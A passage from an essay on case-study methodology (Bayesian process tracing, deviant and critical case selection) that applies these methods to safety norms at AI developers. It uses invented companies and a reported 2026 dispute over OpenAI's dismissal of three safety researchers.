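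His objection still holds up. In *Beyond Mill*, Seawright reports that qualitative comparison across cases has fallen substantially in esteem, and that a recent argument against it is again that its assumptions are implausible, though he still thinks scholars should compare cases. Interaction between causes is an obvious problem at AI developers. If norms stop work only where managers tolerate a halt, comparing two companies whose managers don't tolerate one would suggest that norms have no effect anywhere.

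Assuming determinism is less of a problem for the universal and necessary versions, because they are already deterministic claims. But measurement error affects every version. Suppose the universal version is true and a researcher studies five developers, with an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking each one for a counterexample. The chance of at least one false counterexample is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

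Dion defends small samples, but only for testing necessary conditions. Critics had condemned studies that look only at cases where the outcome occurred, such as studies of revolutions that include only countries that had one. Dion replies that this is the right way to test whether something is necessary for the outcome. To test whether shared safety norms are necessary for voluntary stops, a researcher should therefore collect voluntary stops and check whether staff shared the norms. Developers that have strong norms but never stop anything are irrelevant to this test.

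Dion discusses Richard Lebow's study of 13 international crises in which deterrence failed. In eight of them, four conditions that are supposedly necessary for deterrence were all present, and Lebow took this as evidence against the theory. Dion points out that it shows only that the conditions do not guarantee success. In the other five crises, the conditions were absent and deterrence failed, as the theory predicts.

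Dion also calculates how much a few cases can support a necessary condition. His example is whether revolutions require a crisis of the state, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose that either norms are necessary, so that every voluntary stop occurs at a company whose staff share them, or they are not, and half of the stops occur at such companies anyway. A researcher who starts with a belief of 0.5 in the necessary version and finds one stop with shared norms should raise it to

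(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67.

One stop without shared norms would reduce the probability of the necessary version to zero. Four favourable stops in a row would raise it to 0.94, and a fifth would raise it above 0.95. A few cases could therefore refute the necessary version or support it fairly strongly.

The result depends on the figure of one half, which is probably too low for AI developers. Safety may be such a common concern among their staff that 90 percent of stops would occur at companies with shared norms even if the norms did nothing. The researcher would then need nearly 30 favourable stops to reach 0.95, and nine developers have probably not provided 30 independent ones. Dion concedes that small samples fail when the alternative resembles the claim this closely. Researchers can also cause this problem by defining norms so vaguely that every company has them, or by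 looking for stops mainly at companies famous for their norms.

A contrary case can also count heavily against a claim without reducing belief in it to zero. Dion considers conditions that are only nearly necessary, such as shared norms that are present in 95 percent of voluntary stops. If the alternative is again that they are present in half of such stops, a single stop without shared norms lowers belief in the claim from 0.5 to 0.09.

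### Testing an explanation inside one case

So far each case has supplied a single fact, such as a stop with or without shared norms. Process tracing uses many more, because it tests an explanation against the sequence of events inside one case. Suppose a team at a developer halted a test, and the claim is that a safety norm led them to do so. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

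odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A prior belief of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. The table uses that prior and invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking-gun test | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Apparent counterexample | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

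A hoop test checks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true. If a safety norm led the team to halt the test, at least one member must have thought it dangerous beforehand, and the team's messages will very probably show it. Finding such a message raises belief in the claim only to 0.66, because a team that halted on a manager's orders might have noticed the danger too. If the team's complete messages contain no sign of concern, belief falls to 0.09.

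A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, such as an engineer writing, "I'd rather finish this run, but nobody on the team would forgive me." Few people write such things down even when they are true, so if the researcher finds no such statement, belief in the claim falls only to 0.42. If the researcher finds one, belief rises to 0.94.

The results can also be combined by multiplication. If the halt passes the hoop test but the smoking gun never turns up, belief in the claim ends at about 0.58. If both pieces of evidence turn up, it ends at about 0.97. Multiplying assumes that the two are independent, given whether the claim is true. It would be a mistake to use the engineer's message for both tests, because that would count the same evidence twice.

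"False" in the table covers several explanations, including an order, a written rule, money and private conviction. Bennett stresses that evidence has some probability under every explanation, and that its weight comes from comparing those probabilities. The explanations must exclude one another, but they can include the same causes. "The team would have halted without the order" and "the team halted only because the norm and the order pointed the same way" both include a norm and an order, but at most one of them is true. With five explanations, the researcher needs only four comparisons for each piece of evidence instead of ten, because comparing each of the others with one chosen explanation also shows how the others compare with each other.

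The last row of the table returns to the universal version and Duhem's problem. Suppose a leaked log appears to show that staff who shared the norms carried on with dangerous work and told nobody. If the universal version is true, the log must be misleading, perhaps because someone escalated by telephone, and the researcher puts the chance of seeing such a log at 0.1. If the universal version is false, the chance is 0.4. The log then lowers belief from 0.5 to 0.2, whereas a confirmed counterexample would refute the claim outright. To lower belief to 0.01, the researcher would have to reduce the chance of a misleading log to about 0.004, for instance by checking phone records and interviewing everyone on shift.

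Popper also wanted an effect that others could reproduce before scientists abandoned a theory, not just a stray report. A second, equally convincing log from another company, with no source of error in common with the first, would lower belief in the claim from 0.2 to about 0.06.

### Choosing the case that should teach most

Evidence can be more or less informative, so a researcher would like to know in advance which case will be the most informative. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), the political scientist Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman set out how to apply explicit probabilities to process tracing. Their *Case Selection* (2022), a chapter of the book that Bennett reviewed, extends the approach to choosing cases. It recommends the case with the greatest expected information gain, which is the one expected to do most to separate the rival explanations.

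They admit that nobody can calculate this properly beforehand, because the evidence and its likelihood ratios are unknown until someone gathers it. Their practical advice is fairly relaxed. *Tasha Fairfield* (2019), the University of Washington's account of a talk she gave there, reports her view that researchers can expect to learn something from any case, need not list the whole population first, and should seek diverse cases and explain their choice. She also saw no need to avoid cases with several plausible causes. Bennett agrees with most of this but thinks it is very useful to do preliminary research on several cases and to name the ones nearly chosen. There are so few AI developers that this takes little effort.

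Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs are less optimistic about single cases. In *Case Selection*, a chapter of their book *Integrated Inferences* (2023), they measure expected learning by how much a case should reduce the variance of the researcher's final estimate. One of their examples has six cases, a possible cause X, an outcome Y and an intermediate step M that the researcher can look for in only two of the cases. Applied to safety culture, X could be strong safety norms, M escalation and Y a halt. Two of the three teams with strong norms halted, as did one of the three with weak norms. The other three teams carried on. Humphreys and Jacobs assume that X never makes M less likely and M never makes Y less likely.

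The expected variance of an estimate of the average effect of norms is 0.0151 if the researcher studies one strong-norm team that halted and one weak-norm team that carried on, 0.0156 for two strong-norm teams that halted, and 0.0173 for the two exceptions. The differences are small, and Humphreys and Jacobs show that a different model or question can reverse the ranking. They therefore reject general rules such as "choose a case where both the cause and the outcome are present" and advise researchers to simulate their own problem.

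A researcher who drops the assumption about the direction of the effects, and has no other prior view about them, learns nothing from studying M in one case. Strong norms might increase escalation, or they might lead staff to fix problems quietly. Reports of danger might lead managers to halt a test, or to rush it through before the news spreads. Someone who thinks all of these equally likely can't tell whether an escalation before a halt is a sign that norms were working. Two cases can help even then, because the researcher can see whether escalation varies with the norms and the halts.

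This seems to contradict both Fairfield's advice and Dion's calculation, in which one case raised belief from 0.5 to 0.67, but the disagreement is about how much researchers know before they start. Dion's researcher began with two hypotheses that gave the evidence definite and different probabilities, and Fairfield and Charman also require a judgement of that kind. It seems fair to assume that a norm of reporting danger rarely makes staff report less, so one case should teach researchers something about safety norms, though probably not much about the whole industry.

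Jacobs doubts that findings generalize as easily as Fairfield and Charman's method implies. In a review printed alongside Bennett's, he considers their example of protest movements in Southeast Asian autocracies. Because they state that their hypothesis covers the whole region, evidence from Vietnam and the Philippines raises their confidence about Thailand as much as about those two countries. The calculation would be the same if they had said that the hypothesis covered every autocracy in the world. By the same reasoning, evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic should not count equally for DeepSeek just because a researcher says that a claim covers all AI developers. Jacobs would build into the probabilities beliefs about how much cases differ. Three strong pieces of evidence from three companies would then usually support a general claim more than three from the same company.

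### Are the probabilities just guesses?

All of these calculations need numbers, and nobody has the data to estimate them for AI developers. For example, a researcher might put the probability that an engineer whose colleagues would disapprove of them says so in writing at 0.3, but that would be a guess. Fairfield and Charman accept that likelihoods in social science will always be partly subjective, because social scientists lack the strong theories and well-understood instruments of some natural sciences. Bennett would like to test whether groups estimate likelihoods better than individuals do, but notes that there are no true values to compare the estimates with.

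Fairfield and Charman recommend reporting the likelihood ratios and showing the result for different priors, so that readers can substitute their own. This resolves much of the disagreement about priors. A sceptic who initially gave a probability of 0.1 to the claim that a norm caused the halt would still reach about 0.63 after finding the smoking-gun message. The approach helps less with disagreement about the likelihoods. If the sceptic thinks that engineers like to appear principled and would write such a message 10 percent of the time even if an order had caused the halt, the message raises a prior of 0.5 to 0.75 instead of 0.94. The conclusion is very sensitive to the probability of seeing the message if an order caused the halt, which is the smallest number in the calculation and the hardest to estimate.

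Jacobs thinks that researchers should go further and derive their probabilities from a written model of how the process works. Fairfield and Charman had objected that such a model may offer "only a veneer of objectivity", since someone has to choose its settings. Jacobs grants that the model is subjective, but replies that it shows readers what the researcher believes and forces the numbers to be consistent with each other. A researcher who writes a narrative without numbers also has to judge how surprising each piece of evidence would be, and readers can't easily see or dispute that judgement.

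Even so, two decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. Ranges are more honest. If the probability of the engineer's message when the claim is false could be anything from 0.02 to 0.1, the researcher's belief in the claim after finding the message should be between 0.75 and 0.94. That range is wide, but all of it is above 0.5, so the message still supports the claim. For weaker evidence, the range will often include values on both sides of 0.5, and then the researcher can't tell whether the evidence supports the claim or counts against it.

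## Deviant cases

People often call an event at an AI developer surprising without saying what they expected instead. A researcher who wants to study a deviant case has to be more explicit, because deviance is the distance between the outcome she observes and the outcome that a stated model predicts. Seawright and Gerring define it for case i as

deviance(i) = |yᵢ − (b₀ + b₁x₁ᵢ + … + bₖxₖᵢ)|.

Here yᵢ is the observed outcome, x₁ᵢ to xₖᵢ are the causes in the model, and the b's are their weights. The expression in brackets is the predicted outcome. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a company can be deviant because its staff behaved much better than the model predicts. A perfect prediction scores 0, and there is no upper limit. No fixed score makes a case deviant, so researchers usually choose from the highest-scoring cases.

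Seawright and Gerring used countries' wealth to predict how democratic they were in 1995, on a scale from −10 to +10. The prediction was off by more than 10 points for eight countries, all of them less democratic than predicted: Croatia, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Morocco, Singapore, Syria and Uzbekistan. More countries fell far below their predicted scores than far above them, which Seawright and Gerring took as a possible sign that the model was incomplete.

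These countries are deviant only relative to a particular model. If a researcher added oil income to the model, Iran might fit it and some other country might not. Seawright and Gerring also allow the model to be a theory stated in words, or even common sense. But two people who rely on common sense may have different models in mind and so disagree about whether an event is surprising, even if they agree on every fact.

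### Five invented developers

Suppose a researcher has scored five developers on the strength of their safety norms, from 0 to 10, using interviews about what staff expect of each other. She also knows what percentage of staff's risk warnings reached someone with the power to stop the work. Before collecting any of this data, she wrote down a prediction, y = 10 + 8x, where x is norm strength and y is that percentage. Afterwards she fitted a line to the five results and got y = 25.2 + 3.97x.

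| Developer | Norm strength (x) | Warnings escalated (y) | Fixed prediction | Miss | Fitted line | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 25% | 26% | 1 | 33% | 8 |
| B | 4 | 44% | 42% | 2 | 41% | 3 |
| C | 6 | 57% | 58% | 1 | 49% | 8 |
| D | 9 | 40% | 82% | 42 | 61% | 21 |
| E | 8 | 75% | 74% | 1 | 57% | 18 |

D misses the fixed prediction by 42 points, and no other developer misses it by more than 2. D misses the fitted line by only 21 points, and E misses it by 18. This happens because the usual fitting method minimises the total of the squared misses. Squaring makes one very large miss count for more than several moderate ones, so the line shifts towards D and away from the others. A researcher who relied on the fitted line and had time for two case studies would pick D and E, and might spend months explaining why E's staff do unexpectedly well, although E was within a point of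 the fixed prediction.

Seawright and Gerring call a case influential if it has a large effect on the model's estimates. One measure of this is Cook's distance, which shows how much the estimates would change without the case. It is about 1.6 for D and about 0.5 for A, the next highest. Without D, the fitted line becomes y = 9.5 + 8.15x, which is very close to the fixed prediction, and D misses it by 43 points. But leaving out each developer in turn does not fully solve the problem, because D is back in the data when the researcher leaves out E, and E then appears to miss by 28 points.

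A single case would rarely matter this much among hundreds, but there are only about nine developers, so it is much safer to fix the prediction in advance, provided it comes from a sensible source, such as a study of hospitals or airlines. If the prediction had been poor, all five developers would probably have deviated from it, and the researcher would have learned more about her model than about any of the companies. Even when the prediction is good, a large deviation from it may just be a measurement error.

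### Finding a missing cause

Most researchers who study a deviant case hope to find a cause that the model leaves out. Suppose our researcher visits D and learns that staff must send warnings through the manager of the project concerned. He can't halt the project himself, and he will miss a deadline if someone else does, so many of the warnings go no further. She adds a variable z, which is 1 at companies with this arrangement and 0 elsewhere:

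y = 10 + 8x − 42z.

The new model predicts 40 percent for D, which is exactly right. But this is no evidence for her explanation, because she chose 42 to close the gap. If D were the only one of the five companies with an office in Lisbon, she could have set z to 1 for companies with one and got the same perfect fit.

She therefore has to test the explanation on companies she didn't use to develop it. Suppose she finds a sixth developer, F, with a norm strength of 7 and the same arrangement for warnings as D. The old model predicts that F escalates 66 percent of warnings, and the new one predicts 24 percent. If the true figure is 27, her explanation has passed a fairly demanding test. If it is 65, the arrangement can't be the whole reason for D's low figure.

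The explanation may also fail on one of the original companies. Suppose A turns out to send warnings through project managers too. The new model then predicts that A escalates −16 percent of its warnings, which is impossible. The researcher could say instead that project managers bury half of all warnings. That predicts 41 percent for D, which is still very close to its actual rate. But it predicts 13 percent for A, which actually escalates 25 percent, so A is now the most deviant of the five. Seawright and Gerring note that a new model can have an entirely different set of deviant cases from the old one.

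She could then look for a difference between A and D and add it to the model. But she needs new cases to test each revision, and few developers are left. She might have to use separate teams or later periods at the same companies, although those are not fully independent of the cases she based the revision on.

The political scientists Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen think a researcher should study a deviant case alongside a typical one, in which the cause led to the outcome as the theory predicts. A researcher who visited only D would find dozens of unusual things about it, and any of them might seem to explain the missing warnings. E is a good comparison because its norms are about as strong and its staff escalate 75 percent of their warnings. The researcher can follow individual warnings through both companies. At E, an engineer tells her team lead, the lead tells the safety committee,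 and the committee delays the launch. If engineers at D also tell their leads but the warnings never reach the committee, the process breaks down between the lead and the committee, and the researcher can ignore anything unusual about D that affects only the earlier steps.

The choice of typical case depends on the model too. Judged by the fitted line, the most typical developer is B, whose norms are weak. Comparing B with D would show how a company with weak norms differs from one with strong norms, but wouldn't do much to explain why strong norms failed at D.

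### Refuting a claim that allows no exceptions

A deviant case can also refute a deterministic claim. Seawright and Gerring point out that any deviant case will do for this purpose if it belongs to the population the claim is about. Under the universal version of the claim about safety norms, staff who widely share them always stop or escalate dangerous work. If a score of 8 or more counts as widely sharing them, E contradicts this claim as long as at least one of the warnings that went nowhere concerned work that staff knew to be dangerous and nobody stopped. E almost exactly matches the fixed prediction, but it is deviant relative to the universal claim, which predicts 100 percent.

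E may even be the better case for this purpose. At D, a defender of the universal version could say that the engineers did all they could and that only their managers failed. Because the universal version allows no exceptions, the size of the miss doesn't matter, and the researcher should prefer the company with the clearest records. She also doesn't need to know why the staff carried on. Her opponents will probably dispute whether E belongs to the population, for example if it had acquired the silent team from another company a month earlier.

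### The dismissals at OpenAI

Researchers rarely have an equation for events at AI developers, so they usually have to state their model in words. For example, many people were surprised by OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, but whether it is a deviant case depends on both the model and the disputed facts.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's security staff called in Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt,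 an outside safety researcher who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information.

The three say they followed the working norms of the time. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues deny that they were the source of the article, which they say damaged their own efforts to get companies to keep models' reasoning visible. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Korbak wrote that OpenAI told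 him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR but gave him nothing in writing. Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext.

OpenAI says that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added, in a statement of 9 October that Financial Express printed in full, that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. In a statement to the US broadcaster NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, the company said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. But *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company did not disclose the specific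 reasons.

### Which model makes the dismissals deviant?

In one model, a developer whose staff share a norm of working closely with outside safety experts does not dismiss people for following it. Under this model, Korbak and Balesni, whose work with outsiders was the main issue, would keep their jobs as long as they followed the norm.

If the researchers' account is correct, the dismissals are deviant cases. They would refute the model if it allows no exceptions. Otherwise, they would be a reason to look for a missing cause, such as a fear of leaks that overrides the norm. If OpenAI's account is correct, the researchers were dismissed for mishandling secrets, which the model does not cover. Everyone agrees that the dismissals happened, so the dispute is about whether the conditions for the model's prediction were met.

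Both accounts could also be partly true, because a company's working norms can differ from its written policies. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. Perhaps staff routinely used Signal with outside researchers and everyone thought this was fine, even though it was always against the rules. The dismissals would then be deviant relative to the norm but not the policy, and the question would be why OpenAI started to enforce the policy in September.

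Other people start from a model in which the dismissals are unsurprising. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Someone who accepts that description would probably expect OpenAI to dismiss outspoken safety staff. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

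Balesni has suggested a less sinister explanation. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as saying that part of him wishes it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If so, the case is still deviant but may have no general cause, since bad luck or bad judgement on the day usually explains part of the gap between a prediction and an outcome.

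### What evidence would decide

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things. If 30 other employees had used Signal with outside evaluators that summer and OpenAI had disciplined none of them, Signal use would be a poor explanation for the dismissals, and OpenAI would have to rely on the breaches it has not described. If it had dismissed or warned everyone it caught, including people who had never criticised it, its account would be much more plausible. Beach and Pedersen also recommend this kind of comparison with a typical case. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, so there should be someone under the same policies who worked with outsiders and kept their job.

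The policies and the dates they took effect would help. The three researchers say policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", while OpenAI calls the policies clear. A written rule from June that named the approved channels would support OpenAI's account. But if the company wrote the rule in late September, the rule can't have been clear to Korbak in August.

Some of the records bear on only part of the dispute. If Wang's account is true, her requests to the IT department almost certainly left a trace, so a complete set of records with no such request would count heavily against her. But finding one would barely weaken OpenAI's account, because a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal on visible reasoning with Greenblatt. A message granting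 this permission would show that the conversation was allowed, but not that he stayed within the limits of the permission.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking. A leaker would have good reason to use them, but so would a security-minded engineer who wasn't leaking anything. If 60 percent of leakers and 40 percent of innocent safety researchers use them, finding them should raise a 50 percent suspicion of leaking to only 60 percent. If Korbak is right that the practice is nearly universal, finding them should barely raise it. The deleted messages can't be used to clear the researchers either, because nobody can read them.

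OpenAI's silence about the details is also hard to interpret. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sympathises with the researchers and bases much of his scepticism on the company's record. But he grants that a company with a good case might find it difficult to share for legal, ethical and practical reasons. If OpenAI would probably have said little whether or not it had a good case, its silence does not favour either account.

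### Testing the explanations on other events

An earlier dismissal at OpenAI looks like a natural test. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi writes that Aschenbrenner credibly claims OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to dismiss him for taking security concerns to the board.

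The striking similarity between these cases does not help to decide whether OpenAI retaliates against critics or is very strict about information. Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni had each raised concerns and also shared something with outsiders, so OpenAI would have dismissed all three under either account. A researcher needs people who did only one of these things.

A little evidence exists about people who criticised without sharing. There is no sign that OpenAI dismissed the staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* en masse, but the company had endorsed that letter itself. Korbak had gone further in a post quoted by thezvi, saying that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI tolerated public criticism from him at least for a while. Cases of people who shared something without criticising the company would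 be more useful, but such people have little reason to publicise their dismissal.

The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside assessors much less access. The first part of this prediction did not come true, since on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, including METR. But the assessors' access is limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they speak to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judges that this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September, and says that all three researchers see it as a retreat.

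These limits fit the researchers' suspicions, but a company mainly worried about its trade secrets would impose them too. Anthropic, which agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access", still told employees not to share model architectures with them. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, assessors were already negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. If he is right, the company was restricting access before it could have used the dismissals as an excuse.

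The remaining staff may also behave differently. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. If that is true, OpenAI could come to resemble developer D, where staff care a great deal about safety but few warnings reach anyone who can act on them. Whether it would count as deviant depends on how the researcher measures norm strength. If she asks staff only what they personally believe, the score may stay at 9 while escalation collapses, and OpenAI will look deviant. If she also asks what they expect of their colleagues, as Bicchieri's account of norms requires, the score will probably fall along with the number of warnings. The model would then predict OpenAI's low rate of escalation fairly well, and the researcher would still need to explain why the norm weakened.

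## Critical cases

A researcher has to choose a critical case without knowing its outcome, unlike a deviant case, which stands out once she knows the outcome. She therefore needs to know a lot about the critical case's other features.

The political scientist Harry Eckstein introduced the idea in 1975 under the name "crucial case". As Gerring (2007) reports in *Techniques for Choosing Cases*, Eckstein's standard was that a theory must fit such a case closely to be trusted, or that no contrary rule may fit the case equally well. Hardly any real case is that decisive, so most researchers use a weaker version and speak of most-likely cases, where a claim should hold if it holds anywhere, and least-likely cases, where it should fail if it fails anywhere.

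Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, describes a critical case more loosely, as one with strategic importance for the general problem. One of his examples is a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. The clinic found one workplace that met every regulation on cleanliness and air quality, rather than sampling the local firms that used solvents. This was a least-likely case for brain damage, so if the workers there had it, workers at careless firms probably did too. If they were healthy, though, the clinic would have learned very little about the careless firms.

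In the 1960s, the sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues instead used a most-likely case to test the thesis that well-paid British workers were becoming middle class. They studied Luton, a prosperous town whose employers were known for high wages and stability, and still found an independent working-class culture. The thesis was therefore probably wrong about less prosperous towns as well. Flyvbjerg adds that a most-likely case for any claim is a least-likely case for its negation, so Luton was also a least-likely case for the survival of working-class identity.

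### Why some results say little

Levy calls the reasoning behind least-likely cases the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York. If a theory holds in a case where it seemed least likely to, it should hold in others. A theory that fails in a most-likely case will probably fail elsewhere too. Levy describes this logic as asymmetric because a success in a most-likely case or a failure in a least-likely one should change a researcher's confidence in the theory only a little.

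Likelihood ratios explain the asymmetry. Suppose a researcher tests the claim that safety norms lead staff to stop dangerous work, using two developers whose staff have equally strong norms. One is a most-likely case, because its managers are cautious and no competitor is close behind. The other is a least-likely case, because its managers resent every halt and its next launch is worth a great deal of money. The probabilities below are invented, and the researcher initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5.

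| Case | Chance of a stop if the claim is true | Chance of a stop if it is false | Belief after a stop | Belief after no stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-likely | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Least-likely | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

If the cautious developer stops work, that is little evidence that the norms caused the stop, because its managers would probably have stopped the work anyway. A stop at the other developer is strong evidence, since almost nothing except the norms could have produced it.

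The drawback is that the informative results are improbable. Before she begins, the researcher should expect a stop at the most-likely developer with a probability of about 0.83, and no stop at the least-likely one with a probability of about 0.78. So roughly four times in five, she will complete a case study and her confidence in the claim will change little. The study may still be worth doing, but anyone who funds it should know these odds.

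A case can also be too hard. If managers at the least-likely developer had removed every way for staff to stop work, the chance of a stop might be 0.05 whether or not the claim was true, and the researcher would learn nothing from either result. McKeown (2016), in *Article Review 56*, makes the problem worse by interpreting a least-likely case as one in which the outcome has its lowest probability under the theory itself. If that probability is zero and the outcome happens anyway, the theory is refuted. A least-likely case can support a claim only if success is improbable under the rival explanations and considerably more probable under the claim.

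Levy therefore thinks the best test is a case that is least-likely for one theory and most-likely for its main rival. He cites Graham Allison's 1971 study of the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders who face nuclear war have strong reasons to act as a single rational decision-maker, so the crisis should have suited the theory that governments behave that way. It should have been a poor fit for theories that explain policy by organisational routine and bargaining among officials. Much of Allison's evidence nevertheless pointed to routine and bargaining, which would have surprised nobody in a budget dispute, and scholars became more confident that those theories applied widely.

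At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a launch where the norm is the only reason to stop, while money, deadlines and the chief executive's wishes are all reasons to go ahead.

### Do social theories predict enough?

Gerring thinks debates about crucial cases have focused too much on whether good cases exist, when most of the difficulty lies in the theories. His model of a successful test is the observation of the solar eclipse of May 1919. Einstein's theory predicted how far the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars near it in the sky, and no other theory predicted that amount. One set of observations was enough to win the theory wide acceptance.

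Gerring borrows another example from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach. If a soothsayer predicts that you will meet a dark stranger and you do, you won't be very impressed, but you would be badly shaken if she had also given the correct number of hairs on his head. Gerring thinks most social theories are too loosely specified for a single case to provide decisive support. Even the theory that democracies don't fight each other, perhaps the closest thing social science has to a law, allows for so many routes from democracy to peace that no single case can strongly confirm it.

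"Safety norms lead staff to stop dangerous work" is a vague prediction, and staff could stop for other reasons. A defender of the claim could make it riskier by adding details, for example that engineers will stop a test before any manager writes to them, that the next shift will refuse to restart it without an explanation, and that colleagues on other projects will take their side. If all of this happened at a developer where managers wanted to continue, it would be much harder to explain without safety norms.

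Gerring is more optimistic about refutation, provided that the theory allows no exceptions. Political scientists once held that a divided country could be stable only if its divisions cut across one another, so that opponents on one issue were allies on another. Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands, where the divisions reinforced one another and politics stayed peaceful, is widely seen as refuting this. Gerring considers the Netherlands a better choice than India or Papua New Guinea, where social peace has sometimes broken down. He grants that defenders could still call the theory probabilistic or restrict it to ethnic divisions.

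He also finds many uses for ordinary least-likely cases. Lily Tsai's research in China tested whether villages with strong social solidarity are better governed. Li Settlement, a village in Fujian province, was poor and isolated and had no democratic institutions to keep officials honest, yet it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which were rare in rural China. The conditions that usually produce good government were missing, but solidarity was present. Likewise, a developer can be a least-likely case for the power of safety norms only if its staff hold those norms and all other conditions work against them.

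### Disputes over the label

Researchers can make almost any case sound like a hard test. Rapport (2015), in *Hard Thinking about Hard and Easy Cases in Security Studies*, counted at least 36 articles in one journal since 1997 that explicitly relied on most-likely or least-likely reasoning. He found that the labels usually looked plausible but often became doubtful on closer inspection.

In one of his examples, constructivists, scholars who explain state behavior through norms, identity and culture, turned to military security in the 1990s. This was supposedly the hardest case for their theory, since states whose survival is at stake should care about little besides power. Critics answered that the constructivists had chosen easy cases. The same dispute could arise over any AI developer. It looks like a hard case for showing that norms matter because billions of dollars are at stake, but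 it looks like an easy one if the company recruits people who worry about AI.

Rapport distinguishes two ways to justify the label. Researchers can point to countervailing conditions, which are features of the case that work against the predicted outcome. Or they can take the Bayesian approach, which McKeown describes as bringing in information beyond what the case provides. Rapport thinks researchers who neglect the Bayesian approach risk drawing the wrong inferences, and he sets out steps for judging how hard a case is. But he concludes that such claims "can normally be challenged on reasonable grounds".

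McKeown doubts that the steps will help much. If a theory names several causes that push in different directions and gives no weights for them, nobody can say what outcome to expect, let alone how surprising the actual one is. Statisticians can tolerate disagreement about starting beliefs because it fades as observations accumulate. A handful of cases is too few for that, so two researchers who disagree at the start may well still disagree at the end. He would rather use case studies to discover how outcomes come about. The political scientist Rohlfing reports a different objection from Beach and Pedersen, that most-likely and least-likely cases make no sense when the aim is to trace a process. That seems too strong here, because a researcher can ask how probable each step would be without the norm, and some steps, such as an engineer defying a manager, would be much more surprising at some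 companies than at others.

It is easy to mislabel a case as critical, as Flyvbjerg found in his own study of city planning in Aalborg, Denmark. He had chosen the city as a most-likely case for rational planning, which was stronger there than anywhere else in the country. If power could override planning even in Aalborg, it could presumably do so all over Denmark. Halfway through the research, he realised that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much stronger than its counterparts elsewhere. Because planning and business were both unusually strong, Aalborg was an extreme case, and he could no longer generalise from it to the rest of Denmark as he had planned. He hadn't foreseen this because scholars had studied local planning far more than local power.

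A researcher can't prevent every such dispute, but she can write some things down before she looks at the outcome:

- the claim, and the conduct that would count as a failure of it;
- every condition she knows of that makes the case easy or hard, including the strength of whatever opposes the norm, with her evidence for each;
- a rough probability of each outcome if the claim is true, and another for each rival explanation;
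- what she would conclude from a mixed result.

It would help if someone who doubts the claim also agreed to the case's label before the outcome is known. Outsiders often hear of an AI developer's decision only after it has been made, so everyone chooses the label already knowing the result. Agreeing on a label before a company's next launch is therefore much more useful than arguing over one after its last launch.

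### Sagan's test

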